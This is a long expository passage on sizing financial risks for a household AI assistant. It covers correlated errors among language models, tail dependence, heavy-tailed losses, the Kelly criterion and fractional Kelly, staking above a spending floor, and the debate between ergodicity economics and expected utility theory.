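In *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 answers per problem from each of three small open models on a set of school mathematics problems. Measured by whether they were right or wrong, the 32 answers were equivalent to only 1.7 to 2.1 independent ones. Each model samples its answers separately, but they are correlated because some problems are harder for it than others, and most of its answers to a hard problem tend to be wrong. For one model, a calculation that assumed independence predicted that a majority vote would almost always be right. The vote was right 82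 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for a single answer. In a wider set of tests, varying the wording of the prompt lowered the correlation by only 16 per cent on average.

Models from different companies also share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of a hundred people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent for independent judges of the same accuracy.

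Some of those errors may be matters of interpretation, since people often disagreed about the sentences too. But the panel did no better on a task with definite right answers, where the nine models were equivalent to 2.0 independent ones. Choosing models from different companies helped little, because pairs from the same family were only slightly more correlated than other pairs.

Using more accurate models may not make their errors less correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with one-third if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. In *Do Large Language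 Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87 per cent. A majority vote of fifteen models in that test was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a majority vote can't pick out a correct answer that only a few models give.

These tests used exam questions and classification tasks, so they don't measure how closely models' errors about household money are correlated. If the correlation were also 0.39, averaging nine models' estimates of the coin bet's edge would reduce τ from $30 to about $20, compared with $10 if the errors were independent. With τ at about $20, the chance of an overall loss on the hundred bets would be about 2.4 per cent. That is lower than the 7 per cent with one model, but roughly eight times what a designer would calculate by assuming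 independence. Averaging would also not remove a bias that all nine models shared.

### Extreme losses

Some risks are only loosely related in ordinary times but fail together in a crisis. Tail dependence measures this as the chance that one loss is extreme when another is, as the cutoff for "extreme" moves to ever rarer losses. In a joint normal distribution, this chance falls to zero for any correlation below 1. With a correlation of 0.5, a loss in the worst 1 per cent comes with an equally rare second loss about 13 per cent of the time, but a loss in the worst 0.1 per cent does so only about 5 per cent of the time. Such a model therefore treats extreme losses as nearly separate events, which would be badly wrong for losses caused by a factory closure.

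Cooke and his co-authors compare three copulas, which are rules for combining separate distributions into a joint one. For each copula, they take two groups of events, give every event a 10 per cent chance of happening and link it to the same hidden cause with a rank correlation of 0.5. They then calculate the probability that more than 70 per cent of the second group happen if more than 70 per cent of the first group do.

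| Copula | Groups of 10 events | Groups of 100 events |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 60% | 84% |
| Normal | 26% | 90% |
| Frank | 14% | 0.1% |

Under the normal copula, no two losses have tail dependence, yet large groups of losses occur together more often than under the Gumbel copula, where pairs do have tail dependence. The assistant can therefore miss the danger if it checks the choices only two at a time, even if it measures tail dependence. It could hardly tell from a household's records which copula is right, so it has to consider the causes of the losses directly.

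Heavy tails are a separate problem and can arise even when losses are independent. A distribution has a heavy tail if rare, very large losses account for much of the total. Suppose a loss is at least $1 and exceeds x dollars with probability 1/√x. This is a Pareto distribution, and its tail is so heavy that the average loss is infinite. One such loss has a 10 per cent chance of exceeding $100. If a person instead bears half of each of two independent losses of this kind, the total exceeds $100 with probability √199/100, or about 14 per cent.

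Splitting raises the risk here because a large total usually comes from one huge loss. Half a loss exceeds $100 only if the whole loss exceeds $200, which is 0.71 times as likely as exceeding $100. But there are now two chances of such a loss, so the total is about 1.41 times as likely to exceed $100. If the probability of exceeding an amount fell with the square of that amount instead, each half would be a quarter as likely to exceed a large amount, and the two together about half as likely, so splitting would reduce the risk.

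In *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022), Chen, Embrechts and Wang prove the general result that a weighted average of independent Pareto losses with an infinite mean is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given amount. Ibragimov (2009), in *Portfolio diversification and value at risk under thick-tailedness*, likewise finds that diversification increases risk when tails are extremely heavy but still reduces it when they are moderately heavy. Ibragimov and Walden, in *Value at risk under dependence and heavy-tailedness*, show that diversification remains best for moderately heavy-tailed losses even when they share shocks, provided that the losses have a finite mean and the portfolio can be divided among all the risks.

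Few household losses fit the extreme case. A broken laptop, for example, costs no more than a new one. Liability for injuring someone and an uninsured hospital bill come closer. Even when losses are capped, splitting them may not be safe. If no loss in the example could exceed $200, and the person had $100 above the floor, replacing one loss with half of each of two independent losses would raise the chance of ruin from 10 to 14 per cent. Spreading the risk across many independent losses would help, because the capped loss averages only about $27. An assistant should check whether a single share of a loss could take the person down to the floor before it relies on splitting.

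### Working through the causes

An assistant can first add up the most that each choice could lose over the year. If the total is less than the person's money above the floor, these losses cannot cause ruin, even if they all happen together. If the total is more, the assistant should list the causes that could make several choices go wrong at once. It can find many of them by checking who pays the person, where they live, whose health they rely on and which lender they would turn to in an emergency.

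For each cause, the assistant then assumes the event has happened and works out what every choice would cost. It also includes losses unrelated to its own decisions, such as missed wages, and excludes any credit or savings that the same event would make unavailable.

Suppose a person has $6,000 above the floor. To save on premiums, the assistant has chosen a $2,000 deductible on the home insurance and a $1,000 deductible on the car, and has declined cover for the boiler. No single one of these choices could use up more than a third of the reserve. A severe storm would bring the following costs together:

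| Cost after the storm | Amount |
|---|---|
| Home insurance deductible | $2,000 |
| Car insurance deductible | $1,000 |
| New boiler | $1,800 |
| Two weeks in a hotel | $1,400 |
| Lost wages | $900 |
| Total | $7,100 |

The storm would take the person $1,100 below the floor. With a $500 deductible on the home insurance, the losses would total $5,600 and the person would stay above the floor. The assistant should compare the extra premium with the cost of other remedies, such as covering the boiler or saving another $1,500.

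If the assistant leaves some causes unprotected, it can add up the yearly chances of all those that would take the person to the floor. The sum is an upper limit on the chance that at least one of them happens, whether or not they are related. A storm that would do this once in fifty years has a 2 per cent yearly chance, which is already too high for someone who accepts only 1 per cent. The list of causes will never be complete, so the person also needs more in reserve than the largest total loss on it.

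The list should also include the assistant's own error. If the assistant has overestimated the edge on each of the hundred coin bets by twice τ, or $60, each bet would lose $10 on average and the whole series would lose $1,000 on average.

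## Sizing stakes when gains and losses compound

Savings in shares or a small business gain or lose a percentage of their current value, so the results compound instead of adding up as they do in Samuelson's fixed $100 bets. Whether a favourable bet makes a person richer then depends on the fraction of their wealth they stake.

### A favourable coin that shrinks wealth

Baumann and colleagues describe a bet on a fair coin in which heads wins 50 per cent of the stake and tails loses 40 per cent. Someone who stakes all their wealth each time gains 5 per cent a toss on average. After two tosses, $100 becomes $225, $90, $90 or $36. The average is $110.25, but three of the four equally likely results are below $100. A win and a loss, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so typical wealth shrinks by about 5 per cent a toss.

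After 100 tosses, mean wealth is about $13,150 and median wealth is about $0.52. The person needs at least 56 heads to be ahead, and the chance of getting that many is 14 per cent. More than nine-tenths of the mean comes from runs with 65 or more heads, but fewer than one run in 500 has that many.

The person can do much better by staking only a share f of their wealth on each toss and keeping the rest in cash. A win then multiplies wealth by 1 + 0.5f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − 0.4f. Wealth after many tosses is the product of these factors. Its logarithm is a sum, and the law of large numbers applies to sums, so the average change in the logarithm settles at:

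g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f)

This growth rate is highest where its slope is zero, which happens when 0.25/(1 + 0.5f) = 0.2/(1 − 0.4f), so f = 25 per cent. Growth is zero when a win and a loss cancel, so that (1 + 0.5f)(1 − 0.4f) = 1. Apart from staking nothing, the only solution is f = 50 per cent, and typical wealth shrinks if the share is larger.

| Share staked on each toss | Mean after 100 tosses | Median | Chance of being ahead |
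|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | $186 | $159 | 82% |
| 25% | $346 | $186 | 69% |
| 50% | $1,181 | $100 | 46% |
| 75% | $3,970 | $15 | 31% |
| 100% | $13,150 | $0.52 | 14% |

The mean rises with every increase in the stake, so an assistant that maximises average wealth would choose the last row.

### What Kelly and Breiman proved

The share that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, here 25 per cent, is called the Kelly stake, after John Kelly of Bell Labs. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler who receives baseball results over a noisy private wire while bookmakers still take even-money bets. If the wire is right with probability q and wrong with probability p, the gambler maximises average capital by betting everything each time, but will eventually go broke with probability one. The growth rate is highest when the gambler bets a fraction q − p of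 their capital, which is 20 per cent if the wire is right 60 per cent of the time.

Kelly showed that a gambler who bets this share will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who bets a different fixed share, and stay ahead. The proof assumes that the games are independent and that the gambler can reinvest winnings and vary the stake freely. Kelly also described a man whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest what he wins. He should maximise his average winnings, because his results add up instead of compounding.

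Kelly compared only strategies that stake a fixed share of the gambler's money. In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, Breiman (1961) compared all strategies, including those that change with past results. He proved that maximising the expected logarithm of wealth reaches a large enough target in the least expected time. He also proved that the ratio of the resulting fortune to that of any strategy that does not approach this one in the long run grows without limit. The theorems cover independent repetitions of a favourable game with finitely many outcomes, and they assume that money can be divided into arbitrarily small amounts. *Optimal strategies for repeated games* extends the results to any bet with a defined average.

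These results hold in the long run, which can be longer than a lifetime. Edward Thorp, a mathematician who used Kelly's method at blackjack and then as a fund manager, gives an example in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (2006). The Kelly stake on an even-money coin that wins 51 per cent of the time is 2 per cent. After 10,000 tosses, someone who stakes 2 per cent has only about a 69 per cent chance of being ahead of someone who stakes 1 or 3 per cent on the same tosses. An assistant that settles 300 choices a year would need 33 years to settle 10,000.

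A deadline can also change the best stake. In another of Thorp's examples, a person with $1 needs $1,024 after ten even-money tosses. They can succeed only by staking everything every time, so the Kelly stake gives them no chance. Kelly accepted that when the number of bets is fixed, the best stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. Knowing how to achieve the fastest growth therefore doesn't settle whether a person should want it.

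### The Kelly stake for Samuelson's bet

For a bet that wins b dollars per dollar staked with probability p, and loses a dollars with probability q, Thorp gives the Kelly stake as:

f* = (pb − qa)/(ab)

For Samuelson's bet, b is 2 and a is 1, so the formula gives a stake of 0.5/2, or 25 per cent of wealth. Growth falls to zero when the stake reaches 50 per cent. The stake was fixed at $100, so whether it was too large depends on the person's wealth.

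| Wealth | $100 as a share of wealth | Typical growth from one bet |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | +3.9% |
| $400 | 25% | +6.1% |
| $300 | 33% | +5.4% |
| $200 | 50% | 0% |
| $150 | 67% | −11.8% |

The average gain is $50 in every row. Anyone with less than $400 stakes more than the Kelly share, and anyone with $200 or less has an expected growth rate that is zero or negative. For a person with a secure salary and large savings, $100 is such a small share of their wealth that gains and losses nearly add instead of compounding, so the average is a good guide.

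A fixed stake also becomes a larger share of a person's wealth after losses. Someone who starts with $500 and stakes $100 on each toss risks 20 per cent of their wealth on the first toss, but half of what they have left after three losses in a row. If they had staked 25 per cent of their current wealth each time, they would have $211 after three losses and would stake $53 next.

### How people size a favourable bet

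In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2017), the investment manager Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey tested whether people find a sensible stake without help. They gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin, and told them that it came up heads 60 per cent of the time. Most participants were students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms. They could bet any part of their balance on either side and keep what they had at the end, up to $250, but they learned of this limit only when a bet could take them to it.

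The Kelly stake is 20 per cent of the balance, bet on heads. In Haghani and Dewey's simulations, a player who always staked 10, 15 or 20 per cent reached the limit about 95 per cent of the time. Only 21 per cent of the real players reached $200, while 28 per cent finished with less than $2. A third finished with less than they started with, and the average payout was $91.

The players' average bet was a reasonable 15 per cent of their balance, but they varied the size erratically. Eighteen of the 61 bet everything on a single flip, and several raised their bets after losses to win the money back. Two-thirds bet on tails at least once. Only five had heard of Kelly's formula, and two of those still did poorly.

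The comparison with 95 per cent is somewhat unfair to the players. That figure applies to someone who makes about 300 flips, but the players averaged 119, partly because some went broke or reached the limit early. With 119 flips, someone who staked 20 per cent each time would reach the limit about two times in three. That is still far better than the players managed, and slow play doesn't explain why so many lost everything.

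Haghani and Dewey also acknowledge that the players probably did not regard $25 as all their wealth. Someone with $1,000 in the bank could lose $25 without much harm. But a player who lost the whole balance on the first bet could make no further bets, and the full half-hour was worth nearly $240 to someone who staked steadily. An all-in bet on heads therefore had a 40 per cent chance of costing the player far more than the amount staked.

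In the simulations, staking 40 per cent, twice the Kelly share, reached the limit about 70 per cent of the time, the same as staking 5 per cent, even though growth at 40 per cent is slightly negative. This happens because large swings often carry the balance past a nearby target before they carry it down. An assistant that judged a stake by how often it reached a target would rate 5 and 40 per cent equally and miss what happens to bettors who fall short of it.

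### Several bets at once

A person rarely has only one bet open. For small bets, the growth rate is roughly the average return minus half the variance, both measured as shares of wealth. If the person places n equal bets, stakes a share f on each, and earns an average of m with variance s² per dollar staked, growth is approximately:

nfm − ½nf²s²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Growth is highest when f = m/(s²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]), where ρ is the correlation between any two bets. The factor in brackets is the one that reduces the effective number of bets. The Kelly stake for a single bet is m/s², so each of the n stakes is the single-bet stake divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Thorp gives a formula that also covers bets with different edges and correlations.

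Suppose the right stake on each of ten bets, taken alone, is 5 per cent of wealth. If their correlation is 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the right stake on each falls to 1.35 per cent, or 13.5 per cent of wealth in all. An assistant that sized each bet as if it were alone would stake 50 per cent in all, 3.7 times the Kelly total.

In this approximation, staking c times the Kelly amount gives c(2 − c) times the maximum growth. Growth is therefore zero at twice the Kelly amount and negative beyond it. At 3.7 times, wealth shrinks more than six times as fast as it would have grown at the Kelly amount. If the assistant sizes ten bets separately, growth falls to zero when the correlation between them is 0.11. With a hundred bets, this happens at a correlation of about 0.01.

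An error shared by every estimate has the same effect. The earlier $30 uncertainty about the coin bet's edge gives the total of a hundred bets five times the variance that luck alone would. So if the assistant must place all the bets before it sees any results, it should cut each stake to about a fifth.

Large bets need an exact calculation. With two of the 60 per cent coins from the experiment, Thorp's formulas give a stake of 19.2 per cent of the bankroll on each if they are independent and 10 per cent on each if they always land the same way. Many real bets are partly correlated. Thorp cites an estimate that two blackjack hands at the same table have a correlation of about 0.5.

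The exact calculation can also recommend alarmingly large stakes. For ten independent Samuelson bets placed together, the Kelly stake is 9.96 per cent of wealth on each, or 99.6 per cent in all, because the chance that all ten lose is only 1 in 1,024. If a single cause decided all ten, the person would have an even chance of losing nearly everything. Thorp notes that an exact answer requires the probability of every combination of results, not just the correlations. An assistant seldom knows those probabilities well enough to justify stakes of this size.

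### Staking part of the Kelly amount

Many gamblers and investors stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, which is called fractional Kelly. Thorp works out the effects for an investment whose price moves continuously and whose owner can adjust the stake at every moment without cost. The table shows excess growth, which is growth above the interest rate on cash. The last two columns assume that rate is zero.

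| Stake as a multiple of Kelly | Share of maximum excess growth | Chance of ever halving wealth | Chance of doubling before halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 44% | 0.8% | 99% |
| ½ | 75% | 12.5% | 89% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 1½ | 75% | 79% | 56% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Someone who halves the Kelly stake keeps three-quarters of the excess growth and cuts the chance of ever losing half their wealth from 50 to 12.5 per cent. Staking one and a half times the Kelly amount gives the same growth as staking half of it, but with a 79 per cent chance of that loss. Someone who cares only about growth and safety therefore has no reason to stake more than the full Kelly amount.

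Half Kelly also shortens the wait before a person can be fairly sure of a profit. If full Kelly gives growth of 10 per cent a year, Thorp's formula implies that an investor needs 80 years for a 98 per cent chance of being ahead. Half Kelly gives slower growth but cuts the wait to about 36 years. Drawing on his own experience and that of blackjack teams he knew, Thorp reports that most people strongly prefer half Kelly or something near it.

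A smaller stake also protects against a mistaken estimate. In the continuous case, the Kelly stake is proportional to the edge, so an assistant that believes the edge is twice its true size will stake twice the right amount. Its excess growth will then be zero. If it stakes half Kelly instead, the same mistake leads it to the right stake. Thorp expects estimates of an investment's edge to be too high more often than too low, partly because people select investments that have done unusually well, and those tend to fall back towards the average.

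In Samuelson's bet, a modest error in estimating the chance of winning can double the apparent edge. If the true chance is 41.7 per cent instead of 50, the average gain on a $100 stake is $25 instead of $50. The right stake is then 12.5 per cent of wealth, which gives growth of about 1.5 per cent a bet. Staking 25 per cent, which would be right if the chance were 50 per cent, gives growth of only 0.1 per cent.

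The language models in Spiro's forecasting test made errors of about this size. With their largest average bias, 14 percentage points, the true chance of winning would be 36 per cent. Betting half Kelly instead of full Kelly would then cut the person's loss from about 3.7 per cent a bet to about 0.5 per cent. Finding an edge at all may be even harder. In *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), every AI model tested on a season of football betting lost money on average.

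### Where the formula gives no protection

In theory, a person who stakes a fixed share of their wealth never reaches zero. But they can still fall below their floor, which the formula doesn't include. At the full Kelly share, the person with $3,000 in the bank and $2,500 of rent and loan payments due would stake $750 on Samuelson's bet. A single loss would leave them $250 short.

Borrowing to invest makes the Kelly stake very sensitive to the assumptions used to calculate it. For an American share index, Thorp assumes an average return of 11 per cent, a standard deviation of 15 per cent and an interest rate of 6 per cent. The stake is then 222 per cent of wealth, which means borrowing $1.22 for every dollar the investor owns. If the investor pays 8 per cent to borrow, the stake falls to 133 per cent.

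Both figures assume that the investor can sell a little after every small fall, but prices can drop too suddenly for that. In October 1987 the index fell 23 per cent in one day, and an investor with a 222 per cent stake would have lost about half their wealth before they could react. For a company with an assumed return of 20 per cent, Thorp's figures give a Kelly stake of 622 per cent, which he says would be unwise in practice. With that stake, a one-day fall of 23 per cent would wipe out the investor's money and leave them owing 43 per cent of their original wealth.

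Many household choices, such as the earlier $60 laptop warranty, come in only one size. For someone who would have $2,220 left after buying the warranty, going without it is exactly a Kelly-sized bet. Richer people would stake less than the Kelly amount and could skip cover on more than one laptop. For someone who would have less than about $1,260 left, going without has negative growth, even though it still saves $20 on average. Growth turns negative at about 1.8 times the Kelly amount, rather than twice, because the bet combines frequent small gains with a rare large loss.

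### Staking only the money above the floor

A person can keep the advantages of proportional staking and protect the floor by applying the Kelly share only to the money above it. The person with $3,000 has $500 above the floor, so the full Kelly stake on Samuelson's bet is $125 instead of $750. After a loss they have $375 above the floor and stake about $94, and after a win they have $750 above it and stake about $188. This maximises the growth of the money above the floor. Their betting losses can never take them down to the floor, provided that they can make their stakes as small as needed, no bet can lose more than its stake, and they count all open bets together.

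The floor can still change. If the car needs a $200 repair, the person's spare money falls from $500 to $300 without any bet, and the right stake falls from $125 to $75. The assistant therefore has to recalculate the stake after every bill and payday. It should also subtract any loss that could come suddenly, such as the cost of the storm in the earlier example, when calculating spare money.

When the stake is fixed at $100, the assistant can instead accept Samuelson's bet only while the person has more than $200 to spare above the floor, because the growth rate of the spare money is zero at $200 and negative below it. Under this rule, someone who starts with $500 to spare stops after a net loss of $300 and never reaches the floor.

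| Rule for up to a hundred bets, starting $500 above the floor | Chance of stopping early | Chance of reaching the floor | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop only at the floor | 9% | 9% | $4,600 |
| Stop at $200 above the floor | 24% | 0% | $3,900 |

The safer rule costs $700 on average because some people who would have recovered stop instead. It is worth using if reaching the floor would cause more than about $7,700 of further harm.

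## Choosing between expected utility and long-run growth

The Kelly stake gives the fastest long-run growth, but a person may prefer slower growth with smaller losses. Expected utility theory allows for that preference. A group of researchers led by the physicist Ole Peters argues that the theory uses the wrong kind of average and that a rational person should maximise growth itself, an approach they call ergodicity economics. An assistant's designer has to take a position on this, because the two approaches give different stakes for the same bet and sometimes different answers about whether to take it.

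### Two kinds of average

An ensemble average covers many people, or many possible outcomes, at one time. As the number of people grows, it approaches the expected value. A time average instead follows one person along a single path for a long time. Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, calls a quantity f ergodic if the two averages are equal:

lim (T → ∞) [f(1) + f(2) + … + f(T)]/T = E[f]

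The left side is the long-run average of f for one person as the number of steps grows. The right side is the expected value, which weights every possible outcome by its probability. If the two sides differ, f is non-ergodic. For f to be ergodic, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, also require that the expected value stay constant over time and that the person's average approach it with probability one.

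Whether a gamble is ergodic depends on what one averages. In Samuelson's bet with a fixed stake, each toss adds $200 to a person's wealth or subtracts $100. One person's average change over many tosses approaches $50, and so does the average change across many people who each toss once. The change in wealth is therefore ergodic, but wealth itself is not, because its expected value rises by $50 with every toss.

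The compounding coin adds 50 per cent to wealth or takes away 40 per cent. Even the change in dollars is non-ergodic here, because its size depends on how much the person has left. The change in the logarithm of wealth is ergodic. It is either +0.405 or −0.511 on each toss, and its average over time and its average across people are both −0.053, which corresponds to wealth falling by about 5 per cent a toss.

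### The case for maximising growth

Peters and Gell-Mann accept only two reasons for a person to care about an expected value. The person may share winnings and losses with a large group, so that the group receives the average. Or the quantity may be ergodic, so that the person will approach the average over time. Someone who decides alone and whose wealth compounds has neither reason to care about expected wealth. Peters objects that expected wealth is an average over all possible outcomes, while a person lives through only one of them.

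One proposal is that a person should maximise the growth rate of wealth over time. This requires finding a function of wealth, v(x), whose changes have the same distribution at every step. Those changes are then ergodic, meaning that their expected value equals their long-run average over time, and the best option is the one with the largest expected change in v. The function v(x) is wealth itself when stakes are fixed and the logarithm of wealth when they compound. It depends only on how wealth changes, so the person's attitude to risk plays no part.

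In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed the logarithm of wealth as a measure of how useful money is to its owner. Treating the logarithm as a utility function gives the same numbers as treating it as a growth rate. In the St Petersburg lottery, for example, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize starts at $1 and doubles with every tail. The expected prize is infinite, yet nobody would pay much for a ticket. Someone with $500 who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth would pay at most about $5.47 under either interpretation.

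Peters suggests that differences in caution may come less from temperament than from circumstances. A person who maximises growth looks bold when stakes are fixed and timid when they compound. The same dollar bet also looks riskier to a poor person than to a rich one, because it is a larger share of the poor person's wealth. An assistant that notices a client refusing favourable bets should therefore check how large the bets are relative to the client's wealth before attributing the refusals to loss aversion.

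### What this means for pooling

An assistant can add up the average gains of bets whose stakes stay fixed, because a person who keeps taking them will come close to that total, but it cannot do this for bets whose stakes compound. Peters describes two coins. One adds 100 per cent to wealth or takes away 70 per cent, for an average gain of 15 per cent. The other adds 30 per cent or takes away 20 per cent, for an average gain of 5 per cent. After twenty tosses with all the money at stake each time, $100 averages about $1,640 with the first coin and $265 with the second, but the median results are 60 cents and $148.

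For compounding bets, the assistant should instead add up the average changes in the logarithm of wealth. The two sums nearly agree when each stake is a small share of wealth.

The growth rule for fixed stakes also has a weakness, because it ignores the spread of results. It would accept Samuelson's bet of a million dollars at odds of 51 to 49, which gains $20,000 on average. Peters and Gell-Mann would object that fixed stakes are a realistic model only when they are very small compared with wealth, and that a person who has lost a house cannot bet it again. But an assistant would then need to know how small the stakes must be, and the rule sets no limit.

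Most people's finances lie between the two cases. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2026) extends the method to them by letting the size of random swings, b(x), depend on wealth, x. The slope of v at x must then be proportional to 1/b(x). Swings of constant size make v a straight line, and swings proportional to wealth make it the logarithm. Swings proportional to the square root of wealth make it a square-root function, which is less cautious than the logarithm. If swings shrink as wealth grows, v curves upwards and a growth maximiser seeks risk.

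The method works only if the average drift in wealth, a(x), also fits the swings. For some constant c, it must satisfy:

a(x) = b(x)[c + b′(x)/2]

An ordinary household can fail this test. Suppose a couple adds $10,000 a year to savings that they hold in shares. The swings are proportional to x, so the formula requires the drift to be proportional to x too. But the drift includes a constant $10,000, so no function v meets the condition exactly. The logarithm would be nearly right once the shares were worth far more than the couple adds each year, but that could take most of their lives. An assistant advising them has to choose an approximation, and its advice will depend on which one it chooses.

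### Why being ahead may not be enough

Samuelson's earlier objection to relying on a high chance of a gain concerned fixed stakes. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, Samuelson (1971) turned to bets that compound. He argued that the strategy with the fastest growth over a long series does not necessarily give nearly the highest expected utility, although other writers had inferred from the law of large numbers that it must.

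One of his examples, which Fight Finance's *coin flip games* reproduces, is an investment that pays either $2.70 or $0.30 for each dollar, with equal chance. If a person stakes everything on every toss, their typical wealth shrinks by 10 per cent a toss, so someone who holds cash is almost sure to be ahead eventually. After a hundred tosses, a person who started with $100 has an 18 per cent chance of having made money, and the median final wealth is about a quarter of a cent.

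If the person's utility is the square root of wealth, each toss multiplies expected utility by ½(√2.7 + √0.3), or about 1.095, which makes it as good as a certain gain of 20 per cent. The hundred tosses are as good as a certain $8.3 billion. The person would prefer the bet to cash however long the series. The chance of ending ahead falls towards zero as the series lengthens, but the tiny chance of an enormous fortune outweighs everything else.

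This proves the logical point, but few people would want an assistant to act on it. Peters (2011), in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, complains that anyone free to pick a utility function can justify reckless behaviour, and the square root is a fair example. But expected utility theory leaves the choice of function to the person, and someone who finds the $8.3 billion absurd has learned that they are more cautious than the square root implies.

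In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (reprinted 2011), Samuelson grants that someone who maximises the average logarithm of wealth will beat him with a probability that approaches certainty as the number of plays grows. But he says that he acts on his own tastes for risk, so being beaten is no loss to him if winning was never his aim.

Merton and Samuelson (1972), in *Fallacy of the log-normal approximation to optimal portfolio decision-making over many periods*, criticized a related shortcut, which treats the logarithm of wealth as normally distributed because it is a sum of many terms. Calculations based on this approximation can get worse as the series gets longer, even though the distribution looks more like a normal curve, because a small error in each period compounds. In the $2.70 example with square-root utility, the approximation values one toss at a certain gain of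 21.7 per cent instead of 20. After a hundred tosses, its answer is about four times the correct value.

William Ziemba, who has written on Kelly's method for decades and corresponded with Samuelson about it, concedes most of this. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (2016), he calls the objections theoretically correct and illustrates them with a simulation that starts with $1,000 and runs through 700 independent bets, each with an average gain of 14 per cent of the stake.

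| Result in 1,000 runs | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Lowest final wealth | $18 | $145 |
| Runs that made no profit | 130 | 46 |
| Runs above $100,000 | 166 | 1 |

He defends the method as practical for people who want very high growth and can bear bad results. He also quotes the economist Harry Markowitz, who thought it fair to say that the faster-growing portfolio "does better" in the long run. Markowitz added that an investor with a finite life and bills to pay need not choose it.

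*On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that maximising the average logarithm of wealth can take very many plays to come out ahead in risky investments, such as business ventures and undiversified speculative shares, but can be nearly sure to win after a moderate number of plays in low-risk ones.

### Two answers to one portfolio problem

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the two approaches on a standard problem. An investor divides wealth between cash that earns interest r and shares with an average return of μ and a volatility (yearly standard deviation) of σ. Let θ be the share of wealth in shares, kept constant by continuous trading. The investor's long-run growth rate is:

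r + (μ − r)θ − ½σ²θ²

This is highest at the Kelly stake, θ = (μ − r)/σ². An investor with constant relative risk aversion γ, the measure of caution about proportional risks introduced earlier, instead maximises:

r + (μ − r)θ − ½γσ²θ²

The solution is θ = (μ − r)/(γσ²). The two rules agree when γ is 1, which is logarithmic utility. If shares return 5 percentage points more than cash and have a volatility of 18 per cent, an investor following the growth rule puts 0.05/0.0324, or 154 per cent, of their wealth into shares, borrowing 54 cents for every dollar they own. An investor who maximises expected utility with γ at 3 puts in 51 per cent.

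The next table shows what happens to $100,000 over thirty years under Toda's assumptions, with an interest rate of zero. The last column gives the certain sum that a person with γ = 3 would find equally good.

| Wealth in shares | Median result | One result in twenty falls below | Chance of a loss | Equally good certain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 154% | $318,000 | $26,000 | 22% | $31,000 |
| 51% | $190,000 | $83,000 | 10% | $147,000 |

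Growth maximisation is much the riskier rule here, although it may sound cautious because its supporters usually illustrate it with a coin gamble that ruins people who try to maximise their average winnings. An investor who follows it has a 69 per cent chance of finishing the thirty years with more than the cautious investor, and would have to invest for about 316 years to raise that chance to 95 per cent. If shares suddenly fell by 40 per cent, the growth maximiser would lose 62 per cent of their wealth and the cautious investor would lose 21 per cent.

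Neither formula includes the number of years, so under these assumptions a young person has no more reason than an old one to move from 51 per cent towards 154. The formulas also give fractional Kelly a basis in expected utility. Staking half of the Kelly amount is right for someone with a γ of 2, and staking a third is right for someone with a γ of 3. Ziemba reports that Samuelson thought a γ of 2 explained people's behaviour better than logarithmic utility did.

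### Whether the critique describes the theory correctly

Many economists deny that expected utility theory contains the mistake Peters attributes to it. Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang replied to him in *Nature Physics* in 2020. According to the Tinbergen Institute's *Views of fellows Peter Wakker and Tong Wang on the ergodicity problem* (2020), they think his work is based entirely on elementary misunderstandings. Toda cites a 2022 paper by Ford and Kay as making the same charge.

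The disagreement is largely about what an expected value is for. Peters says that expected utility theory implicitly assumes people can interact with copies of themselves in parallel universes. But as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formulated it in 1944, the theory starts from how a person ranks uncertain options. If the rankings meet certain consistency conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value reproduces them. This doesn't require the person to receive the average or repeat the gamble.

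Expected utility theory can also handle compounding. In the portfolio problem, Toda applies the utility function to wealth at the end of the period, and the distribution of that wealth reflects every compounded gain and loss. Unless the person is indifferent to risk, an assistant that multiplies average returns together and calls the result expected utility is misapplying the theory.

Peters and Adamou repeat the charge in a stronger form without mentioning these critics. They write that a person who maximises expected utility is guaranteed to lose utility over time unless the utility function matches the way wealth grows. The portfolio problem is a counterexample. The investor with γ at 3 has a long-run growth rate of 2.1 per cent a year above the interest rate, so with probability one their wealth and utility both rise in the long run. They rise more slowly than the growth maximiser's,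 whose rate is 3.9 per cent. Only an investor with γ below 0.5 would take so much risk that growth fell below the interest rate.

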